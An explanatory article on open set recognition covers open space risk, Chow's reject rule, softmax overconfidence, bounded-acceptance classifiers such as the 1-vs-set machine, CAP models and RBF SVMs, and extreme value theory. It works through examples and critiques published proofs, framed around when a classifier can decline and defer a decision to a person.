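# Can open space risk tell an AI system when to decline and defer?

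## Why is being unsure different from facing something unknown?

Open set recognition means classifying inputs from categories in a system's training data while rejecting inputs from any other category. An ordinary classifier cannot reject anything because it gives every input a label from a fixed list, so a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs will also label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other. According to Geng, Huang and Chen's *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), Walter Scheirer, Terrance Boult and colleagues first formally defined the problem in 2013. They also proposed that designers limit open space risk, which measures how much of the space far from the training data a classifier still labels as a known class. If such a limit held for modern AI systems, it could help determine when they should stop and hand a decision to a person. Engineers already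 had a rule for stopping based on the classifier's confidence, but that rule misses some inputs, and the case for open space risk begins with them.

A known class, in what follows, is a category present in training, and an unknown class is one that appears only after deployment.

### From a photograph to a probability

Developers build a neural-network classifier by fitting its parameters to labelled examples, here pictures of cats and dogs. The early layers of the network turn the pixels of a picture into a list of numbers, its features, often hundreds or thousands of them. If each number is a coordinate, every picture becomes a point in a feature space, and training tends to gather the cats in one region of that space and the dogs in another. The last layer then computes one score for each class, a logit, and a formula named softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

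$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1. The largest value is the classifier's confidence. A picture with a logit of 2 for cat and 0 for dog gets a cat probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.88.

The airplane's true label is not on the list, but the formula still splits a total of 1 between cat and dog. If the logits are −4 for cat and −9 for dog, the picture scores badly as either animal. But softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 5, so the cat probability is still 0.993. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, credit Ofer Matan and colleagues with noticing in 1990 that softmax can give a class a high score on very little activation.

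Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network trained only on cats and dogs learns whatever features tell those two apart. Its training doesn't reward features that separate animals from aircraft. If an airplane shares some of the features that mark a cat, the network will produce lopsided logits and label it a cat with high confidence, even if the two look little alike.

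### When to answer and when to decline

A system can answer an input by giving a label or taking an action. It can also decline, or abstain, which means giving no answer and taking no action on that input. Or it can defer, which means declining and passing the decision to a person or another system. Photo album software can leave a picture unlabelled and do nothing more, but a hospital system that declines to read a scan has to send it to somebody. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of deferral, in which a doubtful prediction is handed to a human expert. Deferring takes up the expert's time and helps only if the expert does better than the system, so it needs to be evaluated separately from declining.

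The classic rule for declining comes from C. K. Chow, whose work on the subject goes back to 1957 and who set out the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong one cost 1, and a rejection cost $c$. If the highest class probability is $p$, then answering costs $1-p$ on average. Declining costs $c$ for certain. The cheaper choice is therefore to decline whenever

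$$p \le 1 - c,$$

which is how *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule for any number of classes. A rejection cost of 0.2, the case worked in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), puts the threshold at 0.8.

Suppose a wrong label costs $10 and a rejection costs $2. The picture with a cat probability of 0.88 has an expected error cost of $1.20, less than the $2 rejection cost, so the system should answer. At a probability of 0.70, the expected error cost is $3.00, so the system should decline.

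The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class to compensate. But the rule also requires the list of classes to be complete, and better estimates can't fix an incomplete list. Geng and colleagues use this requirement to distinguish classification with a reject option, which still assumes a closed set of classes, from open set recognition, which drops that assumption.

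At the same prices, the assumption can lead to an expensive mistake. Suppose 95% of the cats and dogs at some spot in feature space are cats. The classifier correctly reports 0.95, so the expected cost of an error is 50 cents and the system answers under Chow's rule. But if four in ten of the inputs landing on that spot after deployment are airplanes, the chance that the next one is a cat is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Answering then costs $4.30 on average, more than twice the price of declining. Even a perfectly accurate estimate doesn't prevent this mistake, because it covers only cats and dogs.

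### Two reasons to decline

Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, argue that uncertain inputs differ from unknown ones, and that a method for rejecting the former does not handle the latter. An uncertain input lies where known classes overlap, like a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. An unknown input belongs to none of the known classes, and it may not be blurred at all. Hendrickx and colleagues make much the same distinction between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. They add that a model which learns only the border between classes can support ambiguity rejection, but cannot tell whether a new input is novel because it has no information about which inputs are common.

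An example with one feature shows why a linear classifier's confidence can't reliably flag unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the training cats lie around +3 on a line and the training dogs around −3, with the decision boundary at 0, and the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by the position $x$. The cat probability is then $1/(1+e^{-x})$. A slightly odd cat at +1 gets 0.73, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 declines. An object at +10, seven units beyond the typical cat, gets 0.99995 and the label "cat". Confidence depends on distance from the boundary, so it keeps rising as an object moves past the cats, even though the object is getting farther from the training data.

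Many deep networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly far enough from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks made of ReLU units, a common component that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions and computes a linear function within each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, the gap between the largest and the others grows without limit, and confidence tends to 1. The theorem covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the region. Hein and colleagues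 conclude that a reject option based on confidence cannot catch these inputs.

Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Pixel values have a fixed range, so real images can't be scaled up indefinitely, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. But even after they forced the scaled noise back into the allowed range, ordinary networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of it. They also proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on training points. Those bumps fade with distance, so the probabilities even out across the classes far from the data. Whether a classifier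 is overconfident about remote inputs therefore depends on the shape of its score function.

### Measuring the misses

Three measures recur in tests of rejection. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random known input above a random unknown one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. Suppose the cat-dog classifier receives 20 photographs of cats and dogs and 5 of other things, with these confidences:

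| Confidence | Cats and dogs | Other things |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1 |

Pairing each of the 20 known photographs with each of the 5 unknown ones gives 100 pairs. The known photograph has the higher confidence in 0 + 14 + 19 + 19 + 20 = 72 of them, so the AUROC is 0.72. Chow's threshold of 0.8 accepts 19 of the 20 known photographs, or 95%, and 2 of the 5 unknown ones, so FPR@95 is 40%. Coverage is 21 out of 25, or 84%. Even if the system labels every cat and dog correctly, 2 of its 21 answers are wrong.

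Real classifiers do worse than this toy example. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, using the highest probability and three related scores. Average FPR@95 was above 60%. They found errors in both directions. The networks gave low confidence to ordinary ImageNet photographs that have several correct labels, and the scores separated these from photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, received the same confidence as known inputs. Similarly, a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another with 96% accuracy had an FPR@95 above 92% on a dataset that pairs questions with sentences.

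There is also respectable evidence that networks usually become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared networks on familiar and unfamiliar inputs across eight datasets. As inputs became less familiar, outputs usually moved towards a constant, cautious prediction. For a classifier, that prediction roughly matches the overall frequency of each class, so confidence falls. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs fit the learned weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the network's constant terms largely determine the output. Dhamija and colleagues had earlier found the same shrinkage in a digit classifier, whose feature vectors had a mean length of 95 for known inputs and 32 for unknown ones.

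This is consistent with the theorem about ReLU networks, which concerns inputs scaled up without limit. It means that the airplane at +10 is not typical, and that many unknown inputs land in the low-confidence middle of the feature space, where a threshold will catch them. But Kang and colleagues studied shifts in which the pictures change and the labels stay valid, such as sketches or corrupted photographs of known objects. They also report exceptions, including inputs built to deceive the network. And average confidence can fall while many individual unknowns stay above the threshold, as the 60% figure shows.

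Measuring epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem either. This is uncertainty about which parameters are correct given limited data, and engineers often estimate it by training several networks and comparing their outputs. Li and colleagues observe that it shrinks as data accumulate. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, a classifier's epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but it could still encounter airplanes. In their test, a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting objects outside those classes as its training set grew.

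### Why a background class does not close the gap

The obvious fix is to collect pictures of neither cats nor dogs and train the network to put them in an extra "background" class. This helps. Dhamija and colleagues trained one network only on handwritten digits and another on digits plus a background class of Latin letters, then showed both of them characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. With the threshold set so that 1% of the Devanagari characters passed as digits, the network trained only on digits accepted and correctly labelled 8% of real digits, while the network with the background class did so for 75%. When the threshold was tightened to let through only one Devanagari character in ten thousand, both figures fell to zero.

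The repair works to the extent that the background examples resemble the unknowns that appear later. Training the digit network on colour photographs did not protect it against letters, which look far more like digits, though training on letters did protect it against colour photographs. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with a background class that contained cups and skyscrapers. It classified bottles and cans as background but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. There is no limit to the number of unknown classes, and any background set is a finite sample of the ones somebody thought of.

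Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out what an ideal rule would need. It declines input $x$ when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Big(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\Big)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}.$$

The first term measures doubt about the label, as in Chow's rule. The second compares how often unknown and known inputs occur at $x$. The constant $c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for declining a known input, and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for accepting an unknown one. If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, only Chow's rule remains. A threshold on confidence cannot replace the second term, because when all the known classes are equally likely at $x$, confidence is the same whether unknown inputs are absent there or make up nearly all the inputs.

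The ideal rule generally depends on $P_{\text{out}}$, the distribution of unknown inputs, which a developer rarely has. But Narasimhan and colleagues show that where known inputs never occur, so $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ is zero, the best decision is to decline, regardless of $P_{\text{out}}$. A classifier can apply this without examples of unknown classes, provided it can identify where the known inputs stop.

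## What does open space risk measure, and how can a classifier limit it?

A classifier must work out where the known inputs stop from a finite set of training examples. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally defined open space risk and proposed penalising it during training. Bhavaraju, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) still cite that paper for the problem of open set recognition.

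The definition deals with one class at a time. Let $f(x)=1$ if the classifier accepts the point $x$ as a member of the class, and $f(x)=0$ if it doesn't. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the open space, meaning the space far from the training data, and let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains both the training examples and the open space under consideration. Open space risk is then

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)=\frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}.$$

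The top of the fraction is the volume of open space that the classifier accepts. The bottom is the volume of everything it accepts.

Computing open space risk requires choosing a distance that counts as "far from the training data". In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) draw a ball of radius $r$ around every training example and define open space as the part of $S_o$ outside all of these balls. Suppose the balls around the training cats together fill a disc of radius 1 in a two-dimensional feature space, and the classifier accepts everything out to radius 2. It accepts an area of $4\pi$, of which $3\pi$ is open, so its open space risk is 0.75. If the designer had picked a larger $r$, so that the balls filled a disc of radius 1.5, the same classifier would have a risk of 0.44.

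### Why measure volume?

Designers want to minimise a classifier's expected error over all the inputs it will meet, but they don't know how those inputs are distributed. Instead, they minimise the empirical risk, which is the average error on the training examples. Scheirer and colleagues observe that this ignores where the training examples are, which designers do know. There is no good basis for assigning the label to an input far from every training example.

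To quantify that observation, Scheirer and colleagues use the principle of indifference: if you have no reason to favour one possibility over another, give them equal probability. In open space, this makes every label equally likely at every point, so a unit of accepted volume carries the same risk wherever it lies. No uniform probability distribution exists over an infinite space, because a constant density would add up to either infinity or zero instead of one. They therefore work inside the large ball and make the risk proportional to relative Lebesgue measure, which generalises length, area and volume.

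They call the ratio only one theoretical possibility. It leaves out how serious different errors are, how often each class occurs and how its members are distributed. One could add these, but for unknown classes they would all be guesses.

The principle of indifference has a well-known weakness, which is that the probability it gives depends on which quantity is treated as uniform, and the ratio has the same weakness. Suppose a feature records the size of a square object whose sides can be anything from 0 to 10 centimetres. If every side length is equally likely, the probability that the side exceeds 5 centimetres is 1/2. If every area from 0 to 100 square centimetres is equally likely, the probability of the same event is 3/4. Volume depends on the choice of coordinates in the same way, and the coordinates of a feature space come from a training procedure that had another purpose.

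### Trading open space against training error

A classifier could keep its open space risk low simply by accepting very little. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open set recognition as the search for a function that minimises a sum,

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)+\lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f),$$

where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the empirical risk and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets its weight. Say one classifier has an open space risk of 0.75 and a training error of 0.02, while a tighter one has 0.30 and 0.10. With $\lambda_r=1$ the totals are 0.77 and 0.40, and the tighter classifier wins. With $\lambda_r=10$ they are 0.95 and 1.30, and the looser one does. A designer can also impose hard limits, such as a maximum rate of false acceptances on the training set.

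The sum works as a trade-off only if the designer restricts the shapes that the acceptance region can take. If any shape were allowed, a classifier could accept only a tiny region around each training photo of a cat. Its open space risk and training error would both be zero, but it would reject almost every new photo of a cat. Scheirer and colleagues restrict the choice to a "space of allowable recognition functions", which in their own algorithm means regions with flat sides.

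They also define a measure of how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times|\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}|+|\text{target classes}|}}.$$

The target classes are the ones the system is supposed to recognise. A cat-dog classifier tested on ten classes, including cats and dogs, has an openness of $1-\sqrt{4/12}$, or 42%. If it is tested only on cats and dogs, the openness is zero. The square root slows the value's rise towards 100% as testing classes are added. Geng and colleagues found that the formula can give a negative value, such as −5% for 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes. They replace the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which gives 11% for the same case.

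The openness of a test and the open space risk of a classifier don't determine each other. Openness also depends only on the number of classes, not on what they are. Adding eight wildcat species to a cat-dog test makes it exactly as open as adding eight aircraft models, though the wildcats are surely much harder to reject.

### From a half-space to a slab

Scheirer and colleagues began with the support vector machine, or SVM, a standard classifier that separates two groups of training examples with the widest possible gap. A linear SVM's boundary is a flat plane, and the classifier accepts everything on one side of it. This accepted region, called a half-space, is nearly all open space.

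Their algorithm, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the SVM's, on the far side of the class. In the earlier example, the cats are around +3 on a line and the dogs around −3, with the boundary at 0. With only that boundary, an object at +10 gets the label "cat". A second boundary at +5 rejects it and accepts only the stretch from 0 to +5. In more dimensions, the region between the two planes is a slab.

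The machine first trains an ordinary linear SVM and computes a score for every training example. It places the planes so that they just contain the positive examples, then moves each one from score to score as long as this reduces the sum of slab risk and training error. The slab risk is

$$R=\frac{w}{\delta^+}+\frac{\delta^+}{w}+p_A\omega_A+p_\Omega\omega_\Omega.$$

Here $w$ is the distance between the planes and $\delta^+$ is the width needed to span the positive training examples. The first term grows as the slab widens, and the second grows as it narrows. Their sum is smallest, at 2, when $w=\delta^+$, and rises to 2.5 when the slab is twice or half that width. The last two terms weight the margins next to the near and far planes by $p_A$ and $p_\Omega$, which the user sets. The machine therefore minimises a stand-in that depends on the slab's thickness, and never computes the ratio of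 volumes.

The second plane helped in tests. In one experiment, each classifier had to recognise one class out of 88. It trained on 70 images of that class and 14 from each of five others, then was tested on 30 images of the class and 435 from the other 87 classes. Scheirer and colleagues scored the results by F-measure, which combines the share of accepted images that are correct with the share of the class that the system finds. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because a system that finds one of 100 positive images and correctly rejects 100,000 negatives is 99.9% accurate but has an F-measure of about 0.02. The 1-vs-set machines did significantly better than SVMs with a single plane in all but one comparison. All the two-class methods got worse as openness rose from 42% (30 negative classes in training) to 82% (three negative classes).

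A slab is still infinite, however, because it limits the accepted points in only one direction. The classifier will label an airplane "cat" if it has the cats' value on the one feature that matters, no matter how strange its other features are. Geng and colleagues make the same objection, that each known class still occupies an unbounded region.

Scheirer and colleagues nonetheless give the slab an open space risk of zero, citing a theorem that a slab's share of a ball tends to zero as the ball grows. The theorem is correct, but it compares the slab with the whole ball, whereas their definition compares accepted open space with all accepted space. Under that definition, the risk of a slab in two or more dimensions tends to 1 as the ball grows, because almost all of the slab inside a large ball is far from the data.

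### Two ratios, and what "bounded" means

In 2019 Boult and colleagues kept the numerator, the accepted open volume, but divided it by the accepted volume near the training data. In the example with radii 1 and 2, this gives $3\pi/\pi=3$ instead of 0.75.

The table below compares the ratios for three acceptance regions, each containing the whole radius-1 disc of known data. The ratios for the two infinite regions include only the area within a distance of 100.

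| Acceptance region | Accepted open area | 2013 ratio | 2019 ratio | As the outer radius grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 2 | 9.4 | 0.75 | 3 | No change |
| Strip of width 2 | 397 | 0.992 | 126 | Ratios tend to 1 and infinity |
| Half-plane | 15,905 | 0.9998 | 5,063 | Ratios tend to 1 and infinity |

Within this distance, the strip accepts about a fortieth as much open area as the half-plane does, but the 2013 ratio barely reflects this improvement.

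The 2013 ratio can never exceed 1, because the accepted open space is part of the accepted space. So if "bounded open space risk" means only that the ratio is finite, every classifier has it, including one that labels every possible input "cat". Under the 2019 ratio, the term does distinguish between classifiers, because that ratio is infinite for one that accepts a half-plane and finite for one that accepts a disc. The term is common in this literature. For example, Bendale and Boult (2016) say in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that they prove bounded open space risk for OpenMax, their method for neural networks.

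Each ratio can be calculated from the other. If the 2013 ratio is $R$, the 2019 ratio is $R/(1-R)$, just as a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Keeping the 2013 ratio below a specific limit less than 1, however large the outer ball becomes, is therefore a real constraint. For example, keeping it below 0.9 is equivalent to keeping the 2019 ratio below 9.

Both definitions leave the risk undefined for a classifier that rejects everything, because it accepts no volume and each ratio becomes zero divided by zero. Setting the risk to zero by convention gives a useless classifier a perfect score. The same problem arises without the convention, since a classifier that accepts only a tiny ball around a single training cat has a risk of exactly zero under both definitions. Low open space risk is worth having only in a system that still accepts most of the known inputs it will receive.

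### Scores that fade with distance

A slab is infinite because its score depends on only one direction. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) addresses this with the compact abating probability (CAP) model, whose score for class membership falls as a point moves away from the training data in any direction. "Abating" refers to this decline, and a "compact" region is one that is bounded and includes its edge. The paper's algorithm, the W-SVM, combines a CAP model with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample.

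The theorem is that thresholding such a score confines acceptance to a bounded region, and that a suitable threshold reduces the open space risk to zero. To see why, let $d(x)$ be the distance from a point $x$ to the nearest of $N$ training examples of the class. Suppose the score $M(x)$ is at most $A(d(x))$, where $A$ decreases towards zero as the distance grows.

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ greater than zero, and accept $x$ only if $M(x)>\tau$.
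2. Because $A$ decreases towards zero, there is some distance $\rho$ at and beyond which $A$ is no greater than $\tau$.
3. If the classifier accepts $x$, then $A(d(x))\ge M(x)>\tau$, so $d(x)$ must be less than $\rho$.
4. Every accepted point therefore lies within $\rho$ of a training example. The acceptance region fits inside $N$ balls of radius $\rho$, and its volume is at most $N V_n\rho^n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $V_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1.
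5. Open space starts at distance $r$ from the training examples. If $\tau\ge A(r)$, the designer can take $\rho=r$, so the acceptance region contains no open space and the risk is zero.

The first four steps don't use the outer ball $S_o$. The region here has a finite volume without it, whereas a half-space has to be cut off at the edge of $S_o$ to have one.

Take a single training example in two dimensions, let the score be $e^{-d^2}$, and let open space begin at distance 1. The acceptance region is then a disc whose size depends on the threshold:

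| Threshold | Radius of acceptance | 2013 ratio | 2019 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 0.78 | 3.61 |
| 0 | Unlimited | Tends to 1 | Infinite |

The last row shows why the threshold has to be positive. The score never reaches zero, so a threshold of zero accepts every point in the plane. Even with a positive threshold, a score that decreases everywhere may not exclude any points. If it falls from 1 towards 0.3, for example, a threshold of 0.2 still accepts everything.

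The proof shows that a threshold with zero risk exists, but not that it is useful. Bendale and Boult warn that at this setting a classifier may have "minimal or no generalization ability", meaning it accepts little beyond its training examples. In the table, the threshold of 0.5 rejects a new cat at distance 0.9 from the training example, even though the cat doesn't lie in open space.

### Adding scores together and changing the space

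A real class usually has more than one centre, and real systems usually transform their features before comparing them. Bendale and Boult extended the theorem to cover both cases.

The first case is a weighted sum of CAP scores with non-negative weights. If the weights add up to 1, the sum is an average, which can exceed $\tau$ only if at least one of the scores does. The accepted points therefore lie inside the union of the regions that the individual models would accept at the same threshold, and a finite union of bounded regions is bounded. For zero risk, the threshold must be high enough for every model in the sum. The published proof uses the lowest of the models' individual thresholds, which could let some of the regions extend into open space. Using the highest threshold fixes this. The same reasoning applies to a classifier that uses the largest score instead of the average.

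Softmax divides each class's score by the sum of the scores, which, as Bendale and Boult point out, removes the decline with distance that the theorem relies on. In an example with class means at −3 and +3, each score is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the class mean. An object at +10 is 7 units from the nearer mean and gets a score of about $2\times10^{-11}$ for that class, low enough for any sensible threshold to reject it. Its score for the other class is smaller by a factor of about $10^{26}$, so after the division the nearer class has a probability of almost exactly 1.

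Their second extension concerns linear transformations of the feature space. If the transformation only rotates and stretches the space, it multiplies every volume by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. But many systems use a transformation that discards dimensions, which makes the guarantee much weaker. Suppose each picture has two features and the system keeps only the first, accepting as a cat anything whose first feature is between 2 and 4. The accepted region is a bounded interval in the remaining dimension but an infinite strip in the original plane, the same shape as the 1-vs-set machine's slab. The system maps an object at (3, 100) to the same point as a cat at (3, 0), so it accepts both.

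Bendale and Boult's proof handles this by counting only what lies inside the outer ball. If the ball has radius $r_o$, each discarded dimension multiplies the limit on the accepted volume by $2r_o$. With a radius of 100 and two discarded dimensions, the factor is 40,000. They acknowledge that the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of missing dimensions. Their definition counts a point in the reduced space as open if any open point projects onto it, as (3, 100) does onto the cats. In a large enough ball, a classifier with zero risk in the reduced space could therefore accept almost nothing, although they describe the case of zero risk as clean.

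They put both extensions to work in an algorithm named nearest non-outlier. It modifies the nearest class mean classifier, which averages the training examples of each class and gives a new input the label of the closest average. Nearest non-outlier adds a cut-off. With $W$ as the linear transformation, $\mu_i$ as the mean of class $i$ and $\tau$ now standing for a distance, the score is proportional to

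$$1-\frac{1}{\tau}\left\lVert W^\top x-W^\top\mu_i\right\rVert.$$

Each class's score peaks at the class mean and falls linearly to zero at distance $\tau$. If no class has a positive score, the system answers "unknown". The acceptance region in the transformed space is therefore a set of equal-sized balls, one around each class mean.

Those balls surround the class means, but open space is defined relative to the training examples. If the members of a class form a ring, their mean sits in the empty middle, and the algorithm accepts a region where it has seen no examples. That region is bounded, but the risk need not be zero. In *The Extreme Value Machine*, Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) criticise nearest non-outlier for ignoring how the data are distributed around the mean. Their own method fits a separate fading score to individual training examples.

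Bendale and Boult designed the algorithm for what they named open world recognition, in which a system sets aside inputs it can't recognise, a person labels them, and the system adds the new classes. Adding a class only requires computing another mean. The method therefore includes a form of deferral, though the person's answer mainly helps the system classify later inputs.

To set the cut-off, Bendale and Boult treated some training classes as unknown and looked for the value that best separated them from the rest. Changing it by 20% made little difference. In their largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes from ImageNet, nearest non-outlier improved accuracy by almost 74% over the nearest class mean classifier. Much of that gain comes from being able to reject inputs at all, since the older method can't and so gets every unknown input wrong. A fairer comparison is with the older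 method plus a threshold on its softmax probability. In a smaller experiment, that version did about as badly as the one without a threshold, which fits the arithmetic for the object at +10.

### When a support vector machine closes its region

Some classifiers already have scores that fade. An SVM can replace its flat boundary with a curved one by using a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical points and falls to zero with distance:

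$$K(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}.$$

Its score for a class is

$$f(x)=\sum_i y_i\alpha_i K(x_i,x)+b,$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for training examples of the class and −1 for the others, the weights $\alpha_i$ are never negative, and $b$ is a constant known as the bias term. The classifier accepts $x$ if the score is positive.

Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, proved that the sign of $b$ decides whether the acceptance region is bounded. Far from all the training examples, every similarity is close to zero, so the score is close to $b$. Beyond some distance, the classifier therefore rejects everything if $b$ is negative and accepts everything if $b$ is positive. They state the theorem as "if and only if the bias term is negative", but when $b=0$ the region may be bounded or not, because the sum can approach zero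 from above or below, depending on the data. LIBSVM, a widely used software library, subtracts the bias term instead of adding it, so anyone checking this there has to reverse the sign.

A negative bias also yields an explicit distance. Let $S$ be the total weight of the positive examples. A point can get a positive score only if it lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(S/|b|)}{\gamma}}$$

of one of them, since otherwise even their combined similarity couldn't outweigh the bias. With $S=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $b=-0.2$, the distance is 1.52. With $b=-0.002$ it is 2.63. So the sign of the bias settles whether the region is finite, and its size depends on the other numbers too.

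Ordinary training often produces a negative bias. Mendes Júnior and colleagues checked SVMs on 22 data sets. On average, 98.5% of the classifiers trained to separate one class from all the others had a negative bias, compared with only about half of those trained to separate one class from one other. They suggest that in the first arrangement the negative examples tend to surround the positive ones. In a small example with a ring-shaped class, nothing surrounded the ring, and its classifier had a positive bias.

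A system that combines several classifiers accepts an infinite region if even one of them does. Even if 98.5% of classifiers are bounded, about one in seven ten-class systems would have at least one unbounded class, assuming the failures were independent. Mendes Júnior and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that pushes the bias down, and during the parameter search they discard any setting that leaves the bias at zero or above.

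The resulting classifier came first on most of the reported measures, closely followed by the Extreme Value Machine, which also guarantees a bounded acceptance region, and PISVM, whose acceptance region can extend infinitely. A classifier can evidently do well on a test without the guarantee, presumably because few test inputs fall in the remote places where the guarantee applies.

### What the theorems establish

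The theorems about CAP models and RBF kernels show that, for a given feature space, distance measure and threshold, the points a classifier accepts fit inside a region of finite size. The theorems assume nothing about the probability distribution of unknown inputs, so they hold whatever the system meets after deployment. However, they do not give the number of unknown inputs that will fall inside the region. Estimating the chance of error from the region's volume requires a further assumption about where those inputs land.

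The designer's choices also determine which inputs the system accepts. Suppose a training cat is at (3, 0), an airplane is at (3, 5), and the system accepts anything within a distance of 2 from the cat. The airplane is 5 units away, so the system rejects it. If the designer instead records the second feature in units ten times as large, the airplane moves to (3, 0.5), and the system labels it a cat under the same cut-off. The acceptance region has an area of $4\pi$ in both cases, and both classifiers satisfy the theorem.

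## How does extreme value theory decide where to reject?

The theorem about compact abating probability models ensures that an acceptance region is finite, but the designer still has to choose its size. Scheirer, Boult and their colleagues wanted to set that size from the training data. They used extreme value theory (EVT) because the edge of a class depends far more on its most unusual members and the nearest members of other classes than on its average member.

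### The smallest value in a large sample

By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent values tend towards a bell curve for a very wide range of starting distributions. The Fisher-Tippett theorem is the counterpart for extremes. If the largest values from many large samples settle into a stable pattern after shifting and rescaling, that pattern belongs to one of three families.

Formally, let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. Suppose there are constants $a_n>0$ and $b_n$ for which the distribution of $(M_n-b_n)/a_n$ converges to some $G$ as $n$ grows, and $G$ is not concentrated on a single value. Then, in the form used by Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*,

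$$G(z)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

wherever the square bracket is positive. The numbers $\mu$ and $\sigma$ set the location and scale, and $\xi$ sets the shape. A positive $\xi$ gives the Fréchet family, which has a long upper tail. As $\xi$ approaches zero the formula turns into the Gumbel family, and a negative $\xi$ gives the reversed Weibull, which has a finite upper limit. For smallest values, flip the sign of every number, and the reversed Weibull becomes an ordinary Weibull.

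The theorem does not guarantee that suitable constants exist. For example, none exist for the number of coin tosses needed to get a first head.

In open set recognition the values are usually distances, and a short calculation shows where the Weibull comes from. Take one training cat, and suppose the chance that a random dog lies within distance $d$ of it is about $c\,d^{\kappa}$ when $d$ is small. With $n$ independent dogs, the chance that none lies within $d$ is

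$$(1-c\,d^{\kappa})^n\approx e^{-nc\,d^{\kappa}}=e^{-(d/\lambda)^{\kappa}},\qquad \lambda=(nc)^{-1/\kappa}.$$

This is a Weibull distribution with shape $\kappa$ and scale $\lambda$. If $n=1{,}000$, $c=0.001$ and $\kappa=2$, the scale is 1, and the chance that no dog lies within distance 1 is 0.3677 by the exact expression and 0.3679 by the approximation. In a plane, $\kappa$ is 2 because the chance that a given dog lies within some distance grows with the area of a disc of that radius. Vignotto and Engelke prove more generally that, around a point where the data have positive density, the shape equals the number of dimensions.

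Rudd and colleagues argue that the smallest distances must follow a Weibull distribution because distances cannot fall below zero and the Weibull is the family with a bound. But a bound alone isn't enough, and the version of the result that Vignotto and Engelke state also requires $\xi$ to be negative. If the chance of finding a dog within $d$ were $e^{-1/d}$, which shrinks faster than any power of $d$ as $d$ approaches zero, the distances would still be bounded by zero, but their minimum would tend to a Gumbel distribution.

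Another, more practical difficulty is that the Weibull starts at zero. If the closest possible dog is 4 units from the cat, the distribution of distances should start at 4. Vignotto and Engelke object that fixing the start at zero rules out perfectly separated classes, which a good feature space is supposed to produce.

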